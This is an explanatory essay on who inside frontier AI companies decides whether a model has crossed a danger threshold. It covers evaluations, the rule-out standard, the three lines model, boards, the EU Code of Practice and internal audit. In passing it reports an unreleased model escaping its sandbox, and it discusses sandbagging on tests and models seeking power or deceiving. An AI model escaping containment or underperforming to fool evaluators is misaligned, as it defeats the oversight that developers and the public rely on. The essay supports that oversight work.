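# Who decides inside an AI company that a model has become too dangerous

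## What has to be decided when a model may be dangerous

A frontier model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task and is at least as capable as the most advanced models of its time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses a similar definition and points out that the frontier moves as models improve. Only a few companies build such models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind.

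All three have published rules for what they will do if a model becomes able to help cause a catastrophe. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a catastrophe means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic (2026) describes the principle behind its rules as an if-then commitment, under which the company should bring in stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a stated level of ability. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic at first also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

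Somebody inside the company has to judge whether a model has reached the stated level, which is the determination. Somebody also has to choose the response, which can be adding safeguards, restricting access, delaying, pausing or releasing. One group can make both decisions, or the company can divide them between groups.

### Thresholds, evaluations and safeguards

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, written down in advance, at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an association of AI developers, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

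Developers could instead base thresholds on training computation or risk. The amount of computation used to train a model is easy to measure, but a small model may be dangerous and a large one harmless. A risk threshold would directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues give the example of US aviation, where failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Nobody can yet estimate AI risks nearly as reliably, so developers mostly rely on capabilities, which are easier to test than risk and more closely related to danger than training computation.

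For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) in creating known biological or chemical threats. Assistance is "counterfactual" if it goes beyond what the same people could have got from the tools available in 2021.

OpenAI has two risk levels for hacking, High and the more severe Critical. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits in many well-defended systems of real-world importance. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model. If a model is Critical, the company must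 have them during development, and must halt development until it has worked out what they would be.

A safeguard is any measure that makes harm from the ability less likely. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, run automated monitors over its conversations, restrict it to vetted users, or guard its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. An evaluation is a test of what the model can do, which the company uses as evidence for a determination. OpenAI runs quick automated evaluations on every model its framework covers. When it wants more evidence, it runs slower studies that may involve outside experts or laboratory work. Its biology tests cover five stages in making a weapon, from the first idea to release, and include questions on how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong.

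### The decision in order

A company first has to choose a threshold, long before the model in question exists. The Frontier Model Forum argues that safety decisions become more ad hoc without a threshold set in advance. But thresholds contain words such as "meaningful", "significantly" and "many", and somebody has to choose them. A person who expects to want future models released can press for a higher threshold or vaguer wording, and later for a revision when a model comes close. Revisions are common and often have good reasons. Anthropic, for example, reworded its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in May 2026 to match the threat it had in mind more closely. An outsider who sees only the old and new wording will struggle to tell such an improvement from a change made to let a model through.

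Next, somebody designs the tests. No company can check the biology threshold by asking novices to build a weapon, so designers use stand-ins, such as questions on laboratory method, and set a score that would suggest the model has crossed the threshold. They have a good deal of discretion over both the stand-ins and the score. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. Some of the design therefore has to wait until there is a model to test, when its builders may already be planning a launch.

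A model's test score depends partly on how much effort testers put into elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability. OpenAI aims to test a version that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best available supporting software, but still treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". An executive who controls staff, time and computing power can lower that result by limiting them, without falsifying anything. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps or keeping the best of several attempts. It also found that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late because its teams had used the time to improve elicitation. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk, but testers under a deadline still have to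 choose between finishing on time and testing thoroughly.

Someone must then interpret the results. Scores can mislead, because a model may do well only because the questions were too easy, or fail only because the test software was faulty. At OpenAI, the scores go into a report with any observations that should affect how readers interpret them, and whoever writes the report decides which observations to include. A writer who hopes for release can look hard for an innocent explanation of a worrying result but accept a reassuring one without the same scrutiny.

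At OpenAI this evidence goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders. Based on it, they can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. A request for more research can be scientifically sound, but it can also be a way to delay an unwelcome answer. People who want the model released can influence this step by sitting in the group, choosing its members, or having a say over the members' careers.

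Choosing a response is different from determining whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, because the choice can properly depend on considerations other than danger. Safeguards cost money and slow down work. When OpenAI tightened security around its research in the summer of 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of the computation it monitored. Withholding a model costs even more. OpenAI chose to do this with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports. The people responsible for products and revenue have a legitimate claim to be heard on how to respond. Their influence becomes a problem when it extends to determining whether the model crossed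 the threshold, since the simplest way to avoid an expensive response is to conclude that it didn't.

Finally, someone has to check that the company carried out its decisions and that its safeguards cover what people think they cover. For example, OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. It has since widened the monitoring. A manager who finds a control slow or costly can let it lapse or interpret its scope narrowly, and nobody may notice unless someone else is responsible for checking.

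### Why a determination is a judgment

Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold takes judgment, so it matters who decides. The tests give only indirect evidence, and some are more informative than others.

If a model fails easy questions about laboratory work even after careful elicitation, it is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through that work, so a low score helps to rule out that it has crossed the biology threshold. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that a novice using it could obtain the materials, carry out the procedures and notice mistakes. In February 2026, Anthropic said that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that these results did not make a strong case that the risk was high. It had supported a large trial in a real laboratory to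 learn more, but the results remained ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

Anthropic concluded that capability levels set in advance were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". The difficulty extends beyond biology. In the same month, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The judgment can also depend on models that do not yet exist. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research because of what it expected from future models, though it did not think its newest released model had met it.

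OpenAI bases its determinations on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. This is a sensible way to treat imperfect evidence, but it also means that honest, competent people can disagree about the same results, and that a person's hopes for the model can sway the decision without conscious dishonesty.

### The rule-out standard

A company can decide in advance what to do when the evidence is unclear. Under the rule-out standard, it treats a threshold as crossed unless the evidence shows otherwise. It could instead treat the threshold as uncrossed until someone shows that the model has crossed it.

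Suppose a model passes the quick biology tests and nobody has yet completed a laboratory study. If the worried staff must prove that the model has crossed the danger threshold, they cannot, and it is released without extra safeguards. Under the rule-out standard, the people who want the release must prove that the model has not crossed the threshold. They cannot do that either, so the model gets the safeguards. The evidence is the same in both cases, and only the burden of proof differs. Under the rule-out standard, a missing study holds up the release, so those who want the release have a reason to fund the study.

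OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows the standard in use. On August 7, 2026, the company announced that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. It was still testing the model, but it paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Anthropic reports that it also put the relevant safeguards in place when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold.

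Both companies have proposed a similar burden for developers in general. Anthropic recommends that at each threshold a developer should "make a strong argument" that its systems will not make catastrophe significantly more likely, but it does not commit to following this recommendation itself regardless of what competitors do. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, the kind of full, structured argument from evidence about risk that other dangerous industries use.

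One drawback of the rule-out standard is that some models will carry safeguards they did not need. Anthropic adds that a precautionary finding gives a company little to show to governments or competitors, because "we could not exclude it" is a weak argument for asking others to act. The standard also still requires judgment, since somebody has to decide when the evidence is good enough to rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. If low scores permit a release without further safeguards, anyone who wants that release may also have more reason to favor weak elicitation.

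### Executives, boards and the conflict of interest

Three bodies in a company might hold these powers: the executives, the board of directors, or a board committee. The executives, meaning the chief executive and senior managers, run the company day to day. They set budgets and launch dates, and they hire and promote the people who do the testing. The board has authority over the executives and can appoint and dismiss the chief executive, but it meets only occasionally and gets most of its information from the executives, some of whom may also be directors. A board committee is a group of directors with a particular task, such as overseeing the accounts or the company's risks.

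Whatever its title, a safety committee made up of managers is part of the company's executive side, even if its members are independent-minded. At OpenAI, for example, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of directors oversees the decisions.

The basic difficulty is a conflict of interest. The people who built a model know the most about it, including its oddities and the weaknesses of the tests, but they often gain from its release. They may own shares, have a reputation tied to the launch, or simply believe after long work that the model will do good. Directors usually have less at stake in any one launch, but they also know far less about the model. A company can let the best-informed people decide and accept their bias, or it can give the decision to more detached people, who will be poorly informed unless they can learn about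 the model from sources with no interest in its release.

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society. Participants generally agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how companies set and evaluate thresholds, and that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below them. Most also thought that companies should not set thresholds alone. These are opinions about what could happen and do not measure how often it does. Koessler and colleagues see a similar danger in thresholds that limit risk directly. They argue that fixing the acceptable level in advance makes it harder for a company to talk itself into accepting more risk later, but also creates an incentive to produce artificially low estimates.

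The gains from a launch come soon and are fairly certain, while the harm is uncertain and would fall mostly on people other than the builders. This conflict of interest has limits, because builders would also suffer from a disaster, and many of them chose safety work because they fear one.

### Before the model leaves the company

All these decisions also arise before any customer sees the model. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They point out that the most advanced systems exist first inside the companies that develop them, and that these companies have strong commercial reasons to use them internally, above all to speed up their own AI research. A company might keep its best model in-house for its whole useful life.

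A model can be dangerous before it is released. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's framework already called for some safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model with High hacking ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers unreleased models and includes a section on review before internal deployment.

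Internal use makes the conflict of interest harder to manage. The staff who would judge the model may be the same people whose work it would speed up, and customers, journalists and independent researchers, who might catch an error, aren't using it. Internal use can also spread from one team to the next without a launch date to force a determination, so somebody must decide when one is due.

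## The three lines model applied to a threshold decision

Banks have a conflict of interest much like the one at AI companies. The staff who know most about a loan or a trade often earn more if the bank goes ahead with it. Many banks manage this conflict with the three lines model, which divides responsibility for risk among the people who take it, specialists who challenge them, and internal auditors who check the work of both. An AI company can fit most steps of a threshold decision into this model fairly easily. The determination is harder to place, because the model mainly separates checking from managing, and the determination and the response both count as managing.

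### What each line does

Nobody is sure where the model began. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) mentions theories that it came from the military, sport or quality control. The first explicit mention was probably in 2003, in either a report by the UK's Financial Services Authority or a paper by Roman Kräussl. Bank regulators began to recommend the model after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, which widespread failures of risk management had helped to cause. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) then set out the best-known version in *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013). In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed the model, although the survey left out those who did not know it.

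In the IIA's version, the first line is the managers who run the business. They own its risks, meaning they have to find and control them and fix whatever goes wrong. The second line is specialist functions such as risk management, compliance, security and quality inspection. They help managers design controls, monitor whether the controls work and warn of new risks. Because these functions belong to management and can change the controls directly, the IIA wrote that they "cannot offer truly independent analyses" to the board. Internal audit, the third line, checks the other two and reports to the board and senior management.

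The IIA's 2020 revision of the model also sets out limits on each line. Managers cannot hand their responsibility for a risk to the specialists who advise them. The specialists can challenge a manager's decision, but they remain part of management, whoever they report to. Internal auditors may not make management's decisions or vouch for work they are, or recently were, responsible for. If the board wants assurance about such work, it has to bring in a qualified outsider. To protect the auditors' independence, the board hires and fires their head, and they have free access to the people and data they need.

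### How the model has changed

The 2020 revision dropped "defense" from the model's name. The IIA (2020) explained that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defense. More importantly, the revision relaxed the separation between the lines. In 2013 the IIA had said that risk management is normally strongest with three separate lines, and that companies should combine them only in exceptional situations, mainly when they are small. In 2020 it described the lines as roles rather than departments and allowed companies to blend the first two, so one person could hold both kinds of role. Internal audit still had to be independent of management.

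This matters for an AI company in which the same group builds a model and judges how dangerous it is. That arrangement is ordinary under the 2020 version, but under the 2013 version it is an exception, and someone should explain its effects to the board.

International banking guidance recommends more separation. Guidelines published by the BIS (the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee that sets global banking standards) define risk management, compliance and internal audit as functions with a responsibility "independent from management". Under them, a bank's risk officer should have a kind of independence that the IIA says no second-line role can fully have.

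The IIA replaced the 2020 paper in July 2026. Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a commentary from a company that sells risk-management software, finds the core structure unchanged but notes a longer discussion of overlapping roles. The IIA now says in its *Statements of Position* that safeguards must be in place when the head of internal audit takes on second-line work. The Society for Corporate Governance, an association of corporate secretaries and lawyers, had warned in its *Comment Letter on IIA Stakeholder Review Draft* (2026) that such overlaps could lead auditors to review their own work.

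### Schuett's version for AI companies

Schuett assigns teams at an AI company to each line. The first line runs from the leads of individual research projects or products up to the executives in charge of research and product development. They have to identify risks, estimate them (partly by testing models for dangerous capabilities) and reduce them, for example through further training or better security. The second line is a risk management team under a chief risk officer, together with the legal and compliance team. The chief risk officer reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The third line is internal audit, though an ethics board could share that role if it were independent of management.

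In 2023, Schuett found no public sign that the leading AI companies used the three lines model. The big technology companies had risk teams and internal auditors, but these mostly dealt with dangers to the business, such as lawsuits, and often neglected dangers to society. Smaller research companies usually had neither, though OpenAI had just set up a team to prepare for dangerous capabilities.

Schuett argues that the three lines model would help close several gaps. Sometimes nobody manages a risk, because it is diffuse or because two teams each assume that the other is handling it. For instance, security staff and researchers might each assume that the other had tested whether a new AI model could help hackers. Assigning each risk to a particular manager would make this less likely, and internal auditors could look for gaps that remained. Auditors could also find procedures that look good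 on paper but do not work, and they would give the directors a source of information other than the executives.

The board could instead hire outside auditors. Schuett argues that outsiders may lack context, that companies may not want to show them sensitive research, and that their audits usually cover only one point in time. He recommends using both internal and outside auditors.

He also acknowledges that his case rests on plausibility. He found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk. Researchers cannot randomly assign companies to adopt it, and companies apply it in such different ways that they are hard to compare.

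### Who would do each step

Applied to the steps of a threshold decision, these roles suggest the following division.

| Step | Builders and product managers (first line) | Risk team (second line) | Internal audit (third line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | Advise on what tests can measure | Draft the threshold and any later changes | Check that each change had a recorded reason and proper approval |
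| Testing the model | Run the tests | Set standards for the tests and repeat some of them | Check that testers had enough time, staff and computing power |
| Interpreting the results | Explain unexpected results | Challenge the explanations | Check that the report includes the unfavourable evidence |
| Determination | Make it, or supply evidence for it | Challenge it, or make it | Check that the company followed its own rules |
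| Response | Choose it and carry it out | Advise, and object if it is too weak | Check that the safeguards work and cover what they should |

The board would approve the threshold, since the governing body in the IIA's three lines model decides how much risk the organisation is willing to take.

Either the first or the second line could decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Schuett makes the first line responsible for estimating risk and has the second line monitor and challenge that work. On that reading, the executives in charge of research would judge whether their own model had crossed the threshold, and the risk team could object but not overrule them. The same executives would then choose the response, so a company could follow the three lines model and still leave both decisions to the people who want the release.

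Alternatively, the risk team could make the determination and leave the response to the executives. This would give the second line more authority than it usually has. Schuett counts a legal team as second line only if it has no decision power. Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, a commentary on the IIA's 2026 version, argues that risk specialists may recommend policies but that management, and often the board, must approve them. But a finding that a model can help novices make a biological weapon is not a choice about how much risk to accept. The risk team could therefore make the final finding without having a vote on whether to delay, restrict or release the model. This would also strengthen the rule-out standard, because the builders would have to convince someone else that the model had not crossed the threshold.

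Internal audit should not decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. That is a management decision, and auditors who made it could no longer give the board independent assurance about whether it was sound.

### A safety team that also helps release the model

Suppose a safety research team designs the biology tests and also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Designing the tests looks like second-line work because it adds expertise and a check on the builders, while training the model is first-line work because it is part of making the product. The team is therefore judging its own work when it reports that the refusals are reliable enough for release.

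Schuett puts researchers on alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend) in the first line of his sample organisation chart. He also suggests that companies should generally avoid giving second-line duties to technical safety, ethics, policy or governance teams, which rarely see risk management as their job. He counts lawyers as first line if they are responsible for making the company comply with the law, and as second line if they only give advice. The same test would make a researcher first line if they are responsible for making the model refuse harmful requests, even if their team has "safety" in its name.

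Marks points to a similar problem with information security. Security staff run some controls themselves and also advise on and challenge other people's controls, so they seem to belong in both the first and second lines. He argues that so many functions could count as second line under the 2026 definition that it is unclear what decision by a board or senior manager the model would change. He is right that little depends on the label, but a company can look at single tasks instead of whole teams and ask whether the person doing each one would be judging their own work.

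If the team were split completely, the separate group might know less about the model or get access to it too late. As a compromise, safety researchers could design and run the tests while somebody outside the team approved the plan in advance, repeated the most important tests and signed the report. If some overlap remained, the company could tell the board about it, as the IIA advised in 2013.

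### The chief executive above both lines

In Schuett's sample chart, the executives in charge of research and products and the chief risk officer all report up to the chief executive. If they disagree about a model, the chief executive, who may be under more pressure than anyone to release it, can make the decision. Neither version of the IIA's model gives the risk team a way to overrule the chief executive. In 2013 the IIA placed senior management outside the three lines, as one of the parties they serve, and in 2020 it put the first two lines together under management.

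The board may never hear about the disagreement. According to the IIA, the chief executive is typically management's main contact with the board, and in some countries may also sit on the board or chair it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does second-line work, but the company's leadership makes the final decision.

One remedy is for the chief risk officer to report directly to the board. The IIA considers this fully consistent with its model, and the law requires such arrangements at some regulated financial institutions. But a direct line helps little if the officer is afraid to use it, and a chief executive who controls the officer's pay, budget and job can discourage objections without forbidding them. The officer may then object only in the worst cases.

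The company could make the report automatic. Whenever the risk team could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, and the executives disagreed, the directors would receive both views before the company deployed the model more widely. The officer would then not have to decide whether to bypass the chief executive.

### Risk owners and a chief risk officer

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, separate advice from decisions more firmly than the IIA does. Most of them worked at SaferAI, which specialises in AI risk management. In their framework, each risk has an owner, a senior manager personally responsible for it. A committee of senior managers makes the risk decisions, using go/no-go rules and a procedure for escalating urgent problems. A chief risk officer runs the process and challenges the owners, but must not own risks or make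 the risk decisions. A central risk team supports the officer and prepares information for executives and the board.

A board committee oversees the executives, and internal and external auditors test whether the whole system works. So far this is close to the three lines model. Campos and colleagues also treat culture as central, because staff well below the senior managers are often the first to notice a risk. At each level of management, people have reasons to pass on good news and hold back bad news, so those at the top may learn only a small fraction of what they need to know. The framework therefore includes anonymous channels for reporting problems. It also calls for companies to publish how they govern risk and to report incidents to industry bodies or regulators.

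Campos and colleagues would also leave less room for discretion by pairing each measurable sign of danger with a required level of protection. In a hypothetical example, a model that scores 60% on a set of hacking tasks needs a specified level of security. If the company cannot provide the required protection, it must pause development until it can.

A rule like this changes what a company gains by separating the determination from the response. If a halt follows automatically, whoever makes the determination in effect decides whether to halt, so executives will have a strong reason to want control of it. If executives can choose any response, they have less reason to interfere with the determination, but they can also accept it and do very little. A company could compromise by fixing a minimum response in advance and letting executives choose anything stricter. Campos and colleagues acknowledge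 that linking test scores to real-world risk in this way is still difficult, so someone will have to interpret the scores whichever arrangement the company chooses.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union has a version of this division of roles in its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. The Code gives developers of the most advanced models a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says companies can show compliance in other ways.

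Signatories to the Code have to allocate four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A company can meet this requirement by giving oversight to a board committee or another suitable independent body, and ownership to the executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as research and product development. Support and monitoring go to an executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer. A head of internal audit or someone similar provides assurance by telling the overseers whether the company's risk processes are adequate.

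The Code's ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance roles correspond closely to the three lines, with the board or another independent body above them. The Code is stricter than the IIA's 2020 revision about keeping the chief risk officer out of research and product management, but more flexible about internal audit, since it allows for companies without an internal audit unit.

This allocation covers risk management in general and does not reserve the decision that a model has crossed a threshold for the executive in charge of monitoring. A company could follow it and still leave that decision to its head of research. The Code's rules on records may constrain the decision more. Signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments so that they can show them on request to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. The Code also lists, as a sign of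 a healthy risk culture, not retaliating against people who give the authorities information about serious risks and have reasonable grounds to believe it is true.

### Criticisms from banking

The three lines model has a mixed reputation in banking, the industry that made it popular. In 2013 the UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the model had given banks a misplaced sense of security. According to *Risk management and internal audit*, a position paper from the Chartered IIA (the British auditors' institute), the Commission found that the lines had become blurred. It also found that front-line staff, whom the banks paid for bringing in revenue, had more status than the people in compliance, risk and audit.

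Unclear responsibilities among the three lines are dangerous because each line can assume that another has checked. Schuett quotes two scholars of the three lines model, Howard Davies and Maria Zhivitskaya: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". At an AI company, the builders might test an AI model less carefully because they expect the risk team to catch any mistakes. The risk team might rely on the builders' tests, and the auditors might check only that both had completed the paperwork.

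The Commission wanted banks to keep the three lines, but recommended that they separate them properly, give control staff distinct authority and hold particular non-executive directors personally responsible. An AI company could do the same by naming one person to make the determination, another to choose the response and a director to answer for the oversight of both. The IIA, by contrast, accepted in 2020 that companies could blend the first two lines.

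Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto examined the model's failures at financial institutions in a 2015 paper for the Bank for International Settlements. As Schuett summarises it, they found that front-line staff often had incentives to put profit ahead of reducing risk. Risk and compliance staff worked so closely with front-line staff that they could pick up the same attitudes, and they often lacked the skill to challenge their front-line colleagues. Internal audit depended on individual auditors' knowledge and experience, which might be inadequate.

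The shortage of skill could be worse at AI companies, because few people can evaluate a frontier model and many of them build such models for a living. A risk team may also not realise that it sees only what the front line chooses to show it, as Zhivitskaya observed of banks. A team that can run its own tests on the model is less exposed to this than one that only reads the builders' report. Even skilled and well-informed auditors may not pursue a problem, as happened at Wells Fargo.

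Schuett takes these criticisms seriously but does not think they defeat the model. Companies that suffered scandals while using it may have applied it badly. This is possible, but it makes the model hard to test, since its defenders can blame any failure on poor implementation. The criticisms do suggest that implementation matters most in the second line, which will add little to a threshold decision beyond formal sign-off if it has no status, skill or access of its own.

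Arndorfer and Minto proposed a fourth line of external auditors and supervisory authorities, who would work closely with internal audit. Davies and Zhivitskaya reported objections that more lines would make the model too complicated and that neither firms nor regulators wanted to change its structure. The IIA had already accepted in 2013 that outside bodies could act as additional lines, but warned that they generally gather less extensive information about risk than a company's own staff. For AI developers that sign the EU's Code, the AI Office could do part of this work, since it can ask them for detailed descriptions of their safeguards and of their evaluations, including the results.

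## Internal auditors and embedded outside assessors

The risk team or the executives decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, and an auditor examines how they decided and tells the board how far it can rely on their answer. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, makes the same distinction between two people who report to a board. The chief risk officer tells the directors how large a risk is. The head of internal audit, often called the chief audit executive, tells them how much to trust that report, for instance by warning that its method is flawed. An auditor can therefore find the evidence that a model is below the threshold too weak without claiming that the model has crossed it.

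### Why Schuett thinks AI developers need internal audit

Schuett first argues that directors depend on executives for information and may hear only what the executives think the board wants to hear. He mentions OpenAI, whose board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information and lied to them. Schuett does not claim that internal auditors would have changed the outcome, since many details were not public.

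He then argues that a developer's risk assessments are likely to contain mistakes. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly during training, and people sometimes discover them only long after release. Many of the possible harms have no precedent, so developers have to forecast them with little data, and their methods seem much less sophisticated than those of the nuclear and aviation industries. Researchers also often test the models they are building, and this conflict of interest makes the problem worse. A pause would cost so much that staff have a strong incentive to conclude the safeguards are good enough, or to follow the company's safety rules only superficially.

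Schuett's last premise is that nobody at the frontier developers seemed to be assigned to look for such mistakes. He concludes that some shortcomings will go unnoticed unless somebody deliberately looks for them, and that internal auditors suit the task because they work inside the company but do not answer to its managers.

In a threshold decision, auditors could examine how the company chose which abilities to test, and ask other developers what they test. They could sit in on discussions of the results and challenge interpretations that seem too favourable. With enough technical skill, they could check whether a model deliberately underperforms when it recognises a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Staff could also bring them concerns. Schuett imagines an engineer who believes a model shows early signs of seeking power, and whose research lead threatens to fire them for speaking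 up. The auditors could take the case to the board without sensitive details leaving the company.

These premises make a good case for someone independent with inside access, but a weaker one for employees in particular. The case for employees rests mostly on confidentiality and on their being there all the time.

Schuett concedes that internal audit would slow companies down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and he thinks it plausible that auditors would have found flaws in some of the methods. If the board had then ordered a better assessment, the release might have taken weeks or months longer. Schuett thinks such a delay could be in the company's interest, because rushed releases are costly too. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But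 Bard's mistakes were easy to see, and a company that releases a model with an undetected dangerous ability may lose no money for a long time, so its managers will feel the cost of the delay much more than the benefit.

Internal auditors are formally independent, but senior managers often find informal ways to influence them, which is one reason Schuett wants outside auditors as well. The benefits of internal audit also depend on having auditors who are able and willing to find problems. Few people know both AI and auditing, so he suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing. It may be hard to find auditors who are both independent and expert, because many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them will come from the teams they would have to audit.

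Schuett judges that these limits do not outweigh the benefits. He could not test this against the experience of AI developers. He also thinks governments should not rely on companies to adopt internal audit voluntarily.

### How a company could set up the team

Schuett left the practical design to others. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares options for what auditors should cover, who should employ them, how often they should carry out audits and what they should have access to.

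Audits can cover the model, the systems around it or the company's governance. A model-level audit checks whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect what the model can do, and whether its safeguards hold up under attack. It gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce specialists, interferes most with releases and goes out of date fastest. A system-level audit covers access controls, monitoring, the protection of model weights and the response to incidents. A governance-level audit examines who has authority to decide, what information they get and whether they keep the company's commitments. It costs the least, and its findings stay valid longest.

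Although a determination is a governance decision, auditing it properly takes some model-level work as well as confirming that the right people met and read the right report. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit agency that had risk registers and policies for handling incidents before its 2017 data breach, but had failed to patch known vulnerabilities, which attackers then exploited. In the same way, a safety committee could follow every procedure while relying on a test that the model failed only because the test software was broken.

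A company can employ its auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Employees know the organisation and can see confidential data without it leaving the company, but outsiders may think that the company is just assessing itself. Employees who have moved over from a safety team may also have to audit controls they helped design, unless the company requires a waiting period before they do so. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent. However, besides the problems of context and secrecy that Schuett raised, it may want to sell the company other services, as Enron's auditor did.

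Gomez and colleagues prefer a permanent chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists. The executive proposes a yearly audit plan for the board to approve, directs the work and reports the findings. The executive might be the only auditor to see the most sensitive material, and the specialists would rely on answers the executive had validated. That would protect secrets well, but the board would depend heavily on one person's skill and honesty, which is the weakness Schuett describes.

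In other industries, companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major frontier models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three could appear between yearly audits. They recommend yearly audits mainly for governance and stable systems, more frequent audits for fast-changing risks, and automated checks where practical. A rapid review, which gives less confidence, takes six to eight weeks. They list crossing a threshold among the events that could justify extra audits. Under the rule-out standard, a finding of "not crossed" needs prompt checking at least as much, because it lets a release go ahead without extra safeguards.

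Internal auditors normally have free access, but at an AI company this could be dangerous, because a thief who obtained the weights could misuse the model freely. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest tiers of access. General auditors would read policies, governance documents and staff records on ordinary company systems. Technical evaluators would work with weights, test results and security logs in a clean room, an environment with no outside network and no way to export data. The company could also limit how long evaluators have access and how many queries they can make. OpenAI set such limits when Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined the hidden reasoning of two of its models. If a company withholds technical evidence even under these conditions, the auditors should tell the board that they can give only limited assurance, and explain why.

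### Auditing a finding of "threshold not crossed"

Suppose a company's risk team finds that a new model has not crossed the threshold for hacking, and the chief audit executive decides to check the finding before release. The table lists what the auditors might do. Several of the tests follow examples given by Gomez and colleagues.

| The auditors request | They test | They might discover |
|---|---|---|
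| The threshold, its earlier versions and the reasons for each change | Whether the risk team used the approved wording | Somebody loosened the wording after seeing early results |
| The test plan, budget and full logs | Whether testers made a serious effort to draw out the model's abilities, by rerunning a sample | The score is low because the testers ran out of time |
| Digital fingerprints of the tested model and the release version | Whether the two match | The company trained the model further after testing it |
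| Drafts of the report, comments and minutes | Whether bad results and objections reached the people who decided | An editor removed a tester's warning |
| Interviews with the testers | Whether their accounts agree with the documents | Managers pressed them to finish early |

Suppose the auditors discover that the testers gave the model one attempt at each task when the plan required ten, and that the company has since trained the model further. They would tell the board that the evidence does not support the finding, but not that the model is dangerous. In their report, they would rate how serious the problem is, recommend ten attempts per task on the current version, and record the managers' response, the person responsible and a deadline. They would later check that the new tests had taken place. Under the rule-out standard, the company would meanwhile treat the threshold as crossed, so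 the report would affect the release even though the auditors have no power over it.

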